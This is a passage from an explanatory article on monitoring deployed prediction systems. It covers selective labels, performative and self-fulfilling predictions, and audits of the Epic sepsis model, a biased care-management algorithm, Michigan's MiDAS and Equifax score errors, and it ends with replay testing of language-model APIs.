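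A lender can reduce the cost by varying the probability of approval. It might approve 5% of applicants with a predicted risk between 10% and 20% and only 0.5% of those above 20%, then weight their outcomes by 20 and 200 respectively. This makes the estimate less precise for the riskiest applicants, among whom a wrongful refusal is least likely. Offering smaller loans also limits losses, but a small loan is easier to repay, so the loan size can affect the outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) examines the general case in which decisions alter outcomes.

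The ethical objection is that the lender knowingly lends to people it expects to struggle. Twelve of the 60 end up with a default on their record, partly so that the lender can check its software. The lottery also gives different answers to people with the same score, which is hard to explain to those who lose. But the other 48 borrowers get credit they would have been denied, and if the sample exposes a fault, thousands of later applicants benefit. For small loans with lenient terms, these benefits probably outweigh the harm. The case is much weaker for bail, where someone released by mistake can injure a third person, and for catheterisation, which is invasive and should not be done merely to complete a dataset.

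### Rereading scans that a system called normal

In radiology, a random check needs no risky treatment, because someone can look at the image again. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. UK rules currently require a human to sign off each report. If that changed, hospitals would lose their usual audits, which look for discrepancies in radiologists' reports, and few people report medical device errors voluntarily. The paper therefore suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal.

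Such a check gives an answer within days and lets the hospital recall any patient whose illness it finds. It takes radiologists' time, which is scarce in the UK, although they may benefit from continuing to see normal images. Because the AI should miss very little, the sample has to be large. Suppose it calls 10,000 X-rays normal each month and radiologists reread 2% of them. If 1% of the 10,000 show a missed abnormality, the 200 rereadings will contain two on average, but none in 13% of months. Finding none in 200 rules out only miss rates above about 1.5%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, radiologists would have to reread about 3,000 X-rays without finding a miss. They can also overlook the same faint abnormalities as the AI.

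## What if acting on a prediction changes its outcome?

A hospital uses predictions to change what happens to its patients, so a backtest compares each prediction with an outcome that depends partly on how staff responded to it. This comparison can mislead even when the hospital knows the outcome of every case.

### Success that looks like failure

Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of the 100 would deteriorate, as would 20 of the 900 it doesn't flag. Staff treat everyone flagged, which prevents half of those 40 from deteriorating.

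| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 60 | 40 |
| Correct alerts (precision) | 40% | 20% |
| Recall | 67% | 50% |
| AUROC of the alert | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Fewer patients deteriorate, yet all three measures of accuracy get worse. If the treatment had saved all 40, precision would be 0%. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the pressure never drops, the alert counts as false. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that staff may then lose trust in a model that helps.

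This explanation has limits. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a validation in which the Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of sepsis patients while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Successful treatment could in principle contribute to such a result. But if the alerts had originally covered 80% of the cases, treatment would have had to prevent an implausibly high seven out of every eight flagged cases to bring recall down to 33%.

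### Harm that looks like success

Predictions can also come true because doctors act on them. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, and the backtest counts the prediction as correct.

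The patient might have died even with ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy transformative if it changes the outcome and operative if it changes only how the outcome comes about. The hospital's records look the same in both cases, so doctors can't tell from them whether the treatment would have worked.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can do harm without losing accuracy. In their example, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to the patients with advanced cancer who have the shortest predicted survival, to spare them the side effects. These patients have fast-growing tumours, which respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps most. The figures below are invented, with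 100 patients in each group.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| Deaths among all 200 patients | 100 | 120 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy kills 20 more patients within six months, and the model's ranking looks better because the two groups have moved further apart.

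The formal result uses a deliberately simple setting:

- The treatment, the outcome and the input that the model uses each have two possible values.
- Before launch, the hospital treated either everyone or no one.
- After launch, it treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and they make up one of the two groups.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

Only one group's treatment changes under these conditions. AUROC rises if the groups' outcomes move apart and falls if they move closer, but whether either change is good depends on which group's treatment changed.

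| Who gets treatment after launch | Treatment before launch | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | everyone | harm | benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | no one | benefit | harm |
| Patients at high risk | everyone | benefit | harm |
| Patients at high risk | no one | harm | benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the hospital alerts in the last. A hospital that monitors only AUROC could therefore keep the harmful model and withdraw the useful one. A high AUROC before launch doesn't protect against this, because the conditions for harm don't include it. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful policies sometimes raised AUROC by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects were not extreme.

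A calibration check would have raised a warning in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is calibrated both before and after launch, each group's outcome rate has stayed the same. The hospital must then have left each group's treatment unchanged, or changed it only where the change had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

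This goes a little too far, because withdrawing a treatment that doesn't prolong life can still spare patients its side effects. But the theorem does show that a loss of calibration after launch isn't necessarily a fault. In the simple setting, the direction of the gap even shows whether the new policy helped or hurt a group, with survival below the prediction meaning harm. This works only if nothing else has changed, since sicker patients or a shortage of nurses could produce the same gap.

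### Performative prediction

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem a general form, which they called performative prediction. Instead of one fixed distribution of inputs and outcomes, there is a distribution D(θ) for each model θ that an operator might deploy. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

Risk(θ) = average of loss(X, Y, θ), with (X, Y) drawn from D(θ)

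Suppose the invented lender starts to charge riskier borrowers more interest, which makes their loans harder to repay. For one group of borrowers, the default rate is 3% plus half the rate that the model predicts. The model predicts 4%, so 5% of the group defaults. The lender retrains the model to predict 5%, and then 5.5% of the group defaults. After more rounds of retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 6%.

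A model is called performatively stable when retraining no longer changes it. At 6%, the lender's predictions match the outcomes exactly and the backtest shows no error, although fewer of these borrowers would default if the lender charged them less.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* restates the original theorem that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if εβ/γ < 1. ε limits how far the distribution moves when the model changes, β limits how strongly the slope of the loss responds to changes in the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves. In the lender example with squared error, ε = 0.5 and β = γ = 2. εβ/γ is therefore 0.5, so each retraining halves the remaining distance to 6%.

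Performative effects also undermine a fixed reference window, which contains data from before launch or from an earlier model. If applicants learn that the lender prefers people with few credit cards, many will close some. A drift test will then raise an alarm every month, and the test alone can't show that the model caused the change. The number of cards also predicts default less accurately, because closing a card doesn't make anyone more likely to repay.

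A reference window taken after launch avoids these alarms, but it makes the model's effects, including any harm, part of the baseline. The lender should start a new window whenever it changes the model or the threshold, and keep the pre-launch window to measure how far the population has moved since then.

### Retraining on affected outcomes

Operators often respond to a poor backtest by retraining the model on recent data, which can make matters worse. Suppose the hospital treats patients whose predicted risk is above 30%. A group with a 40% risk without treatment gets treated, and only 20% deteriorate. The retrained model predicts 20%, so staff stop treating the group, and 40% deteriorate again. The next retraining restores the treatment, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. The convergence theorem doesn't apply because a tiny change in a score near the threshold can determine whether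 a patient is treated.

In the ECMO example, retraining perpetuates the harm instead. The hospital has refused ECMO to transplant patients and they have died, so the new model predicts 0% survival instead of the old model's 9%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital won't find out that it could now save some transplant patients.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated such effects in 2023. As HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports, they used data on 130,000 critical care admissions in two health systems and tested three scenarios:

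1. A hospital retrains a model after using it.
2. It introduces one model after another.
3. It uses two models at once, so that acting on one affects the other.

In the first scenario, a retrained model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. If these are percentage points, the model would flag 90 to 390 more of every 1,000 survivors. No method of updating the models preserved performance in every scenario. The exact losses depend on how the simulation assumed staff would respond, so they don't predict what a particular hospital would lose. But the second and third scenarios show that launching one model can damage another model's data.

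Retraining is even harder when the lender doesn't know whether refused applicants would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* studies both problems together. In one example, every applicant would repay, but the model can learn only how strongly a single input counts in an applicant's favour. The lender approves the 10% of applicants with a favourable value for that input. They all repay, so retraining gives the input as much weight as the model allows and pushes the predicted repayment of the other 90% towards zero. If the lender had everyone's outcomes, retraining would set the weight to zero. This error occurs even if nobody reacts to the model.

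The paper's remedy is to estimate a range of possible repayment probabilities for each refused applicant, based on similar people whom earlier models approved, and then train the model to minimize the worst-case loss over that range. In a simulation with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each, the model's loss was close to that of a model trained on everyone's outcomes.

To calculate the ranges, the lender needs a limit on how quickly repayment probability can change between similar applicants, and it can't learn this from data on approved applicants. When the researchers estimated the limit from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants, they got 0.287 instead of the true 0.15. Using the estimate raised the loss by only 0.001 but left the model further from the stable one (a distance of 0.363 instead of 0.212). The method therefore still needs expert knowledge or some random approvals. The stable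 model it is meant to find may also be a bad one, as in the interest rate example.

### Accounting for the treatment

The easiest remedy is to record what staff did after each prediction and when. This doesn't change patients' care, so it mainly requires staff time and work to link the records, though privacy rules may restrict how long a hospital can keep them. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If they usually do, a fall in accuracy may mean that they are preventing the outcomes the model predicts, but they could also be following bad advice.

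Recording which patients were treated isn't enough to measure the treatment's effect. Suppose staff treat only the sicker half of the 100 flagged patients. Without treatment, 30 of these 50 would deteriorate, and treatment halves that to 15. Of the 50 untreated patients, 10 deteriorate. A simple comparison would make the treatment look harmful, because 30% of treated patients deteriorate and only 20% of untreated patients do.

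*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This weakens the feedback but discards data. If staff act on almost every alert, hardly any high-risk patients will be left in the data.

The hospital can instead estimate how many patients would have deteriorated without treatment. If a clinical trial has shown that the treatment halves the risk, and 15 treated patients deteriorated, then about 30 of the treated patients would have deteriorated without it. Adding the 10 untreated patients who deteriorated gives 40 out of 100, the correct precision. But if the hospital wrongly believes that treatment cuts the risk by only a quarter, it will estimate 20 instead of 30, and calculate a precision of 30 out of 100.

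Models for prediction under intervention account for the effect of treatment by estimating each patient's outcome under a stated treatment. Without trial data, they need records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and nobody can verify from the records alone that nothing is missing. They also need comparable patients who went untreated. This approach doesn't require withholding care from anyone, but a hospital without comparable untreated patients shouldn't use it to justify withdrawing a treatment.

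### Holding out a random group

With a randomised hold-out group, the hospital doesn't have to guess what would have happened without the alerts. The software scores every patient but hides the alerts for a random tenth, who receive the usual care. Of the 100 patients flagged each month, 10 are in this group, so after a year the hospital has 120, enough to estimate the 40% precision to within about 9 percentage points. It can also retrain the model on the hold-out group, whose outcomes the alerts have not affected.

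Hiding alerts does serious harm if they work. About 24 of the 120 patients would deteriorate when an alert could have prevented it, or fewer if doctors notice the danger themselves. Hiding them is defensible while the hospital doesn't know whether they help, as is usual at launch. Once there is good evidence that the alerts prevent serious harm, the hospital shouldn't hide them, even if its backtest then becomes harder to interpret.

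When a prediction is self-fulfilling, the hold-out group may be better off. In the radiotherapy example, everyone in the group would keep their treatment, and the survival of those with fast-growing tumours would show what similar patients outside the group had lost by going without it. With ECMO, holding patients out means using scarce machines for people with a poor prognosis, possibly at the expense of others. A lender has an easier choice because it can charge a random group of riskier borrowers the ordinary interest rate and accept some lost income. It should never raise anyone's rate at random just to test its model.

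### Judging the policy by its results

The hospital could also check whether patients do better with the system than without it, instead of whether the predictions came true. Comparing results before and after launch is easy but unreliable, because other things change too. Liu and colleagues note that the effect of risk scores on jail populations is difficult to separate from that of reforms prosecutors made at the same time.

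Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns groups of caregivers to work with or without the model. Randomising whole wards prevents nurses from applying what they learned from the alerts to patients in the comparison group. But patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so such trials have to be large. Suppose 10 wards use the model and 10 don't, with 500 patients each, and the model lowers the rate of deterioration from 6% to 4%. With a correlation of 0.01 between patients on the same ward, the 10,000 patients provide only as much information as about 1,670 independent patients. The trial would have slightly less than a 50% chance of finding a significant difference.

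Trials are also slow. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year trial of a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University, which raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. By the time a trial ends, the operator may have replaced the model. A trial is also unethical if the comparison group would have to go without help that good evidence already supports.

Results alone don't show which part of a system failed. In another trial that Liu and colleagues describe, caseworkers got access to a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers and largely ignored it. A poor result there is weak evidence about whether the recommendations were right. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes monitoring both the model's accuracy and the patients' outcomes, and starting a trial when the hospital needs to know whether the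 model caused a change. Outcome monitoring would reveal if staff stopped responding to accurate alerts, which a backtest of the scores could miss. But it gives a late warning when the outcome is long-term survival, and without a comparison group it can't show that the model caused the problem.

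## Which malfunctions do both methods miss?

A drift test needs a past period in which the system worked properly, and a backtest needs an outcome that measures the right thing. With some faults, one or both of these are missing. Other faults affect too few cases to change the totals, or arise in a part of the system that nobody checks. Researchers and auditors have documented several such failures but rarely examined what monitoring would have shown, so that mostly has to be inferred from the published numbers.

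### Faults present since launch

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital record-keeping software, released the sepsis model whose alerts surged in the spring of 2020. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
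|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18% of stays, and 88% of its alerts were for patients without sepsis. Its AUROC was only 0.63. Most of the patients with sepsis it did find had received antibiotics in time. Only 183 of them had not, which is 7% of all patients with sepsis.

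Epic responded in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it reduces false positives. But a higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The definition of sepsis better explains why Epic's own tests had looked more favourable. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was correct on its own terms, but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so when a doctor orders them because she suspects sepsis, the score can rise and trigger an alert for something she already suspects.

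The Michigan results appeared in 2021, three years after the release. More than 100 organisations were still using this version in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

A drift test would probably not have helped. A hospital that used its first months with the model as the reference window would have compared poor performance with equally poor performance. It could instead have compared its patients with the 405,000 encounters Epic used to build the model, but only if Epic had shared those data. Even then, a difference between the two groups of patients would not have shown how many sepsis cases the model missed.

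A backtest could have exposed the fault quickly if the hospital had compared the result with a fixed requirement. Michigan had about eight sepsis cases a day, or 56 a week. To meet a required recall of 60%, the model would have had to catch about 34 of them. At its actual recall of 33%, it would have caught 18 or 19, about four standard deviations too few. One week of patients would have been enough, plus the time staff needed to establish who had sepsis. A backtest that checked only for a decline from the model's initial performance could have run for years without a justified alarm.

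Some later accounts attribute this failure to drift. Fosset and colleagues write that the model's performance declined substantially as practices and patients changed, and that it identified only 7% of sepsis cases. But the Michigan study reported results for a single period, so it can't show a decline, and it found that the model identified 33% of cases. The 7% is the share of sepsis patients whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. A hospital that believed the drift explanation might retrain the model or return to an older version, even though the fault had been there from the start.

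A model's performance at launch can also depend on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.83 in external tests of the original model. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse performance in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that buyers often can't rely on vendors' performance figures.

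Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and adapts it to each hospital's past data. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. To compare the systems, they chose a cutoff score for each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
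| Score needed for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Recall if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version did better than the original in all four systems. On the same patients, the original had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14%. But if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, from the first day it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, even without any drift.

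The excluded patients met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic recommends ignoring scores that early because they vary too much. It is reasonable to exclude these patients when measuring the accuracy of the remaining scores. But a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients get a warning should count them as missed, as the last row of the table does.

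### When the target is wrong

A fixed requirement doesn't help if the backtest measures the wrong outcome. American health systems use algorithms to select patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

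The programme was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted patients' medical costs in the following year. It predicted costs well for both groups.

| At the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the next year, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

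If R is the score, C the cost and H the number of chronic conditions, then

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

The gap arises because the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, by an average of $1,801 a year. Suppose each condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a White patient and $1,600 on a Black patient. A predicted cost of $8,000 then corresponds to four conditions for the White patient and five for the Black patient. Both predictions are correct, but the sicker patient gets no higher priority.

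The algorithm would have passed a backtest against costs, even one with separate results for each race. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated it and nine others by how accurately they predicted costs. A drift test would probably have found nothing either, because unequal spending was already in the algorithm's training data. Outside researchers discovered the bias by comparing the scores with a second outcome, the patients' health. When they told the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result.

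Doctors, who could overrule the scores, corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the same hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome. For each model, the table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

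| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by only a few percentage points in the costs and illnesses they capture, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles. To remove the gap completely, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those the hospital automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. A more practical remedy was to have the manufacturer's model predict an index that combined health and cost. This cut the number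 of excess chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

Total cost is a poor target even for an operator that cares only about money, because programmes like this one save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. It is a worse target for an operator that wants to help the sickest patients. The original algorithm could therefore be malfunctioning even though it predicted cost accurately and the programme was partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues do accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice.

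An operator can look for this kind of error by writing down what the system is for and running the backtest against a second outcome with different weaknesses. Blood pressure and blood sugar measure illness more directly than spending does, but people who rarely see a doctor have fewer of these measurements and probably fewer recorded diagnoses. An outcome can also become wrong later. In 2016, international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis from one based on signs of inflammation to one based on organ failure (Fosset et al.). A hospital that still used the old definition in its backtest could have continued to get good results for a condition that doctors no longer called sepsis.

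### Faults in small groups

Black patients made up 12% of the data in the cost study. A fault can be hard to find in a much smaller group, even when the right outcome is measured.

Suppose a system makes errors in 10% of 10,000 cases. In a group of 200 cases, or 2% of the total, a fault doubles the error rate to 20%. The overall rate becomes

0.98 · 10% + 0.02 · 20% = 10.2%

The standard error of the overall error rate is √(0.1 · 0.9 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, so a rise of 0.2 points is less than one standard error. A test of the total at the 5% level would detect it only about 16% of the time. Within the group, errors rise from 20 to 40 and the standard deviation is only 4.2, so a test of the group alone would detect the change about 99% of the time.

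Collecting more data is a slow way to find such a fault in the total. To have a 90% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 10.2%, the operator needs about 194,000 cases. If it tests the group separately, it needs only about 100 cases from the group, which arrive among the first 5,000 cases overall. A lender with 7,000 loans a month would need 28 months of loans to detect the fault in the total, but less than one month's loans to detect it in the group. If the group makes up a share s of the cases, the number of cases needed overall grows roughly with 1/s² when the operator tests the total and with 1/s when it tests the group.

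Drift tests have the same weakness, as in the earlier example of a feed that turned 1% of debts into zeros. If a malfunction affects only a group that makes up 2% of cases, the KS statistic can be at most 0.02, barely above the threshold of 0.019 for two windows of 10,000 cases.

Testing every group would produce many false alarms. Suppose the lender records ten characteristics, each with four categories. That gives 40 groups defined by one characteristic, 720 by two and 7,680 by three, or 8,440 in all. If nothing has changed and the lender tests each group at the 5% level, it should expect about 420 false alarms. The table shows how a Bonferroni correction affects the chance of finding the real fault in the group of 200.

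| Groups tested | Errors needed for an alarm | Probability of detecting the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 99% |
| 20 | 34 | 88% |
| 8,440 | 42 | 39% |

The lender is therefore better off choosing a short list of groups in advance, based on who would suffer most from a fault and where one is likely. It can also search all 8,440 groups in one month's cases and test only the 20 worst on the next month's. A group with 40 errors in 200 cases would usually be among the 20 worst, because chance rarely produces a group that extreme. This delays detection by a month, and the fault has to last long enough to appear in both samples.

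Neither method helps if the lender doesn't record what the affected people have in common. For example, a program might mishandle surnames with an apostrophe. Few lenders would track these applicants as a group, but an employee who reads a few complaints might notice the apostrophes.

Real groups are often too small for a reliable test. Wong and colleagues found that the new sepsis model's AUROC in groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity was closely related to how common sepsis was in each group. In Michigan, only 32 of the patients with sepsis were Asian. If the model caught 60% of them, the 95% interval for its recall would run from about 43% to 77%, so a serious fault could go unnoticed. The four health systems together had 198 Asian patients with sepsis, enough to narrow the interval to between 53% and 67%. Hospitals can combine such counts without sharing patient records, but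 the combined figure could hide a fault that affects only one hospital.

### Faults in the procedure around the model

The software around a model can also fail while the model stays the same. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS (Open Minds, *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System*, 2017). MiDAS decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud.

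Many of the system's fraud accusations were false. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) announced a review of about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. Staff reversed 47.5% of the cases they had reviewed that year and confirmed the rest. At that rate, about 13,300 of the 28,000 accusations would be false, though the cases reviewed by then may not have been typical. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In autumn 2015, two years after the launch, the agency promised that employees would start to double-check the system's findings.

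People accused of fraud, their lawyers and local reporters drew attention to the problem, and the state's Auditor General examined the system in 2016. A drift test could have helped only if the agency had compared MiDAS with the old mainframe and the share of people accused had jumped after the switch.

A small backtest would very probably have exposed the fault. The agency could have chosen 20 accusations at random, had staff investigate them thoroughly, and raised an alarm if four or more were wrong. This rule would give a false alarm less than 2% of the time if the error rate were a tolerable 5%, and would miss the fault less than once in 300 attempts if the error rate were 47.5%.

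Appeals would have been a less reliable source of outcomes. The Michigan AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, strongly criticised the agency in *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*. The article describes accusations made without human oversight and sent to obscure online message accounts. People who never saw the accusation couldn't appeal in time. If 1,000 people were wrongly accused and 200 of them appealed and won, a backtest based on appeals would count the other 800 accusations as correct. This is the selective labels problem again, but here the missing outcomes make the system look better even among people it acted against.

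The appeals did contain a warning, though it was hard to interpret. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that didn't involve fraud. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean 79% of all such decisions were wrong. The appeals backlog reached more than 26,000 in April 2015, but it had started to grow in June 2013, before MiDAS began operating, so MiDAS can't have caused all of it.

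Complaints also reveal only the errors that people want corrected, and someone whose fine is too low has little reason to appeal. A later state audit, covered by Michigan Capitol Confidential, found that the agency had not programmed the software correctly for penalties. In 84% of a sample of 25 misrepresentation cases, the agency had failed to assess the penalty or got it wrong, and undercharging was widespread.

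The wrong credit scores that Equifax sold in 2022 are an example of a short fault that affected a minority of cases. According to Equifax (2022), the fault lasted from 17 March to 6 April and occurred on an old server that the company was about to replace. The server miscalculated some scores, although the information in people's credit reports stayed correct. Equifax estimated that most scores had not changed and that fewer than 300,000 consumers had a shift of 25 points or more. *CFPB orders Equifax to pay $15 million for credit reporting errors* (National Mortgage News) gives a later count of more than 600,000 people whose scores were at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low.

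Equifax's chief executive, Mark Begor, writes in *Open Letter from Mark Begor* that the company identified the problem itself in April. The lenders that used the scores found out later. Disclosures began in May, weeks after the repair, according to Insurance Journal's *Equifax May Face Class-Action Suit After Credit-Score Glitch* (2022).

Drift tests on credit scores would probably not have alerted a lender sooner. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren, 18% of applicants at one big bank had wrong scores, with an average error of 8 points. Suppose the bank compared 10,000 scores from those weeks with 10,000 earlier ones, and that scores normally have a standard deviation of 80 points. If all the errors were in the same direction, the average score would move by 0.18 · 8, or 1.4 points. The standard error of the comparison is 1.1 points, so a test at the 5% level would detect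 the shift only about a third of the time. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions would be about 0.007, far below the KS threshold of 0.019. If some scores were too high and others too low, the average would move even less.

A backtest would have been too late and too weak to detect the error. The invented lender would make about 4,900 loans in three weeks and expect 196 defaults a year later, with a standard deviation of about 14. If 18% of the borrowers had scores that overstated their risk by one percentage point, there would be about 9 fewer defaults than predicted, which is within normal chance variation. The backtest would also exclude applicants whom the lender refused because their scores were too low.

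Equifax could have caught the fault with a replay test, which runs a fixed set of inputs through the software before and after every change and compares the results. Because the credit reports had not changed, the scores should have stayed the same. If the fault changed 18% of scores, a test on 20 stored reports would have had a 98% chance of producing at least one wrong score. The test needs no outcomes and no statistical reference window, and it can run on the day of the change. Lenders can't easily run it themselves when the scoring software is on someone else's server. When the operator changes the model on purpose, the scores should differ, and someone has to check that they differ as intended.

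A fault can also occur after the decision. CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), which Equifax accepted without admitting or denying its findings, describes errors in letters to people who had disputed an entry in their credit file. Between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax sent about 250,000 letters saying that it was still investigating when it had already finished. In 2020, the company had also identified letters that described about 50,000 dismissed bankruptcy cases as discharged, which means that a court has released the person from their debts. Monitoring that covers only inputs, scores and later defaults includes no data on what the letters contained. But Equifax could have found the first error by comparing the number of people it had told that an investigation was open with the number of investigations that were open.

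## Do these methods work for language models and agents?

A large language model reads text and writes more, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the invented lender sends each applicant's bank statements and covering letter to such a model, which recommends approval, refusal or review by staff, with reasons. The lender can still plot the share of refusals on a CUSUM chart and count defaults a year later, but most of the other methods have to change.

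Text such as letters and explanations has no columns to compare. The model also usually runs on the servers of another company, which can change the model, the software that runs it or the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every request) and may not tell its customers. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in compliance documents may then differ from the one customers get.

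Answers also vary from run to run because the software normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same loan application can be approved on one run and refused on the next. Many tasks also have no recorded outcome. Lenders record whether a borrower defaults, but there is usually no such record of whether a summary of a letter left out something important.

### Rerunning the same prompts

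The lender can run a fixed set of prompts with known correct answers every day. Because the prompts never change, a lasting change in the results must come from the model or its serving software. This is the replay test that could have caught Equifax's wrong scores, but a language model fails some tests by chance even when it is working properly.

*PRISM* (2026), a testing tool for companies' chatbots, reruns its full set of tests every day and treats any new failure as drift. If there are 200 tests and each passes 99.9% of the time, at least one will fail on about 18% of days even if nothing has changed. Running each failed test ten more times would separate most chance failures from real ones.

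The same ambiguity affects a finding in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual comparison of Claude models. A database function from one model passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure, but one failure is weak evidence for that. The differences it found between model versions are more useful. One version returned JavaScript when asked for Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. Either difference could break the lender's software even if the content was right.

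Large test sets cost money to rerun. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A lender could afford that for one model, but an auditor who watches hundreds would need something cheaper.

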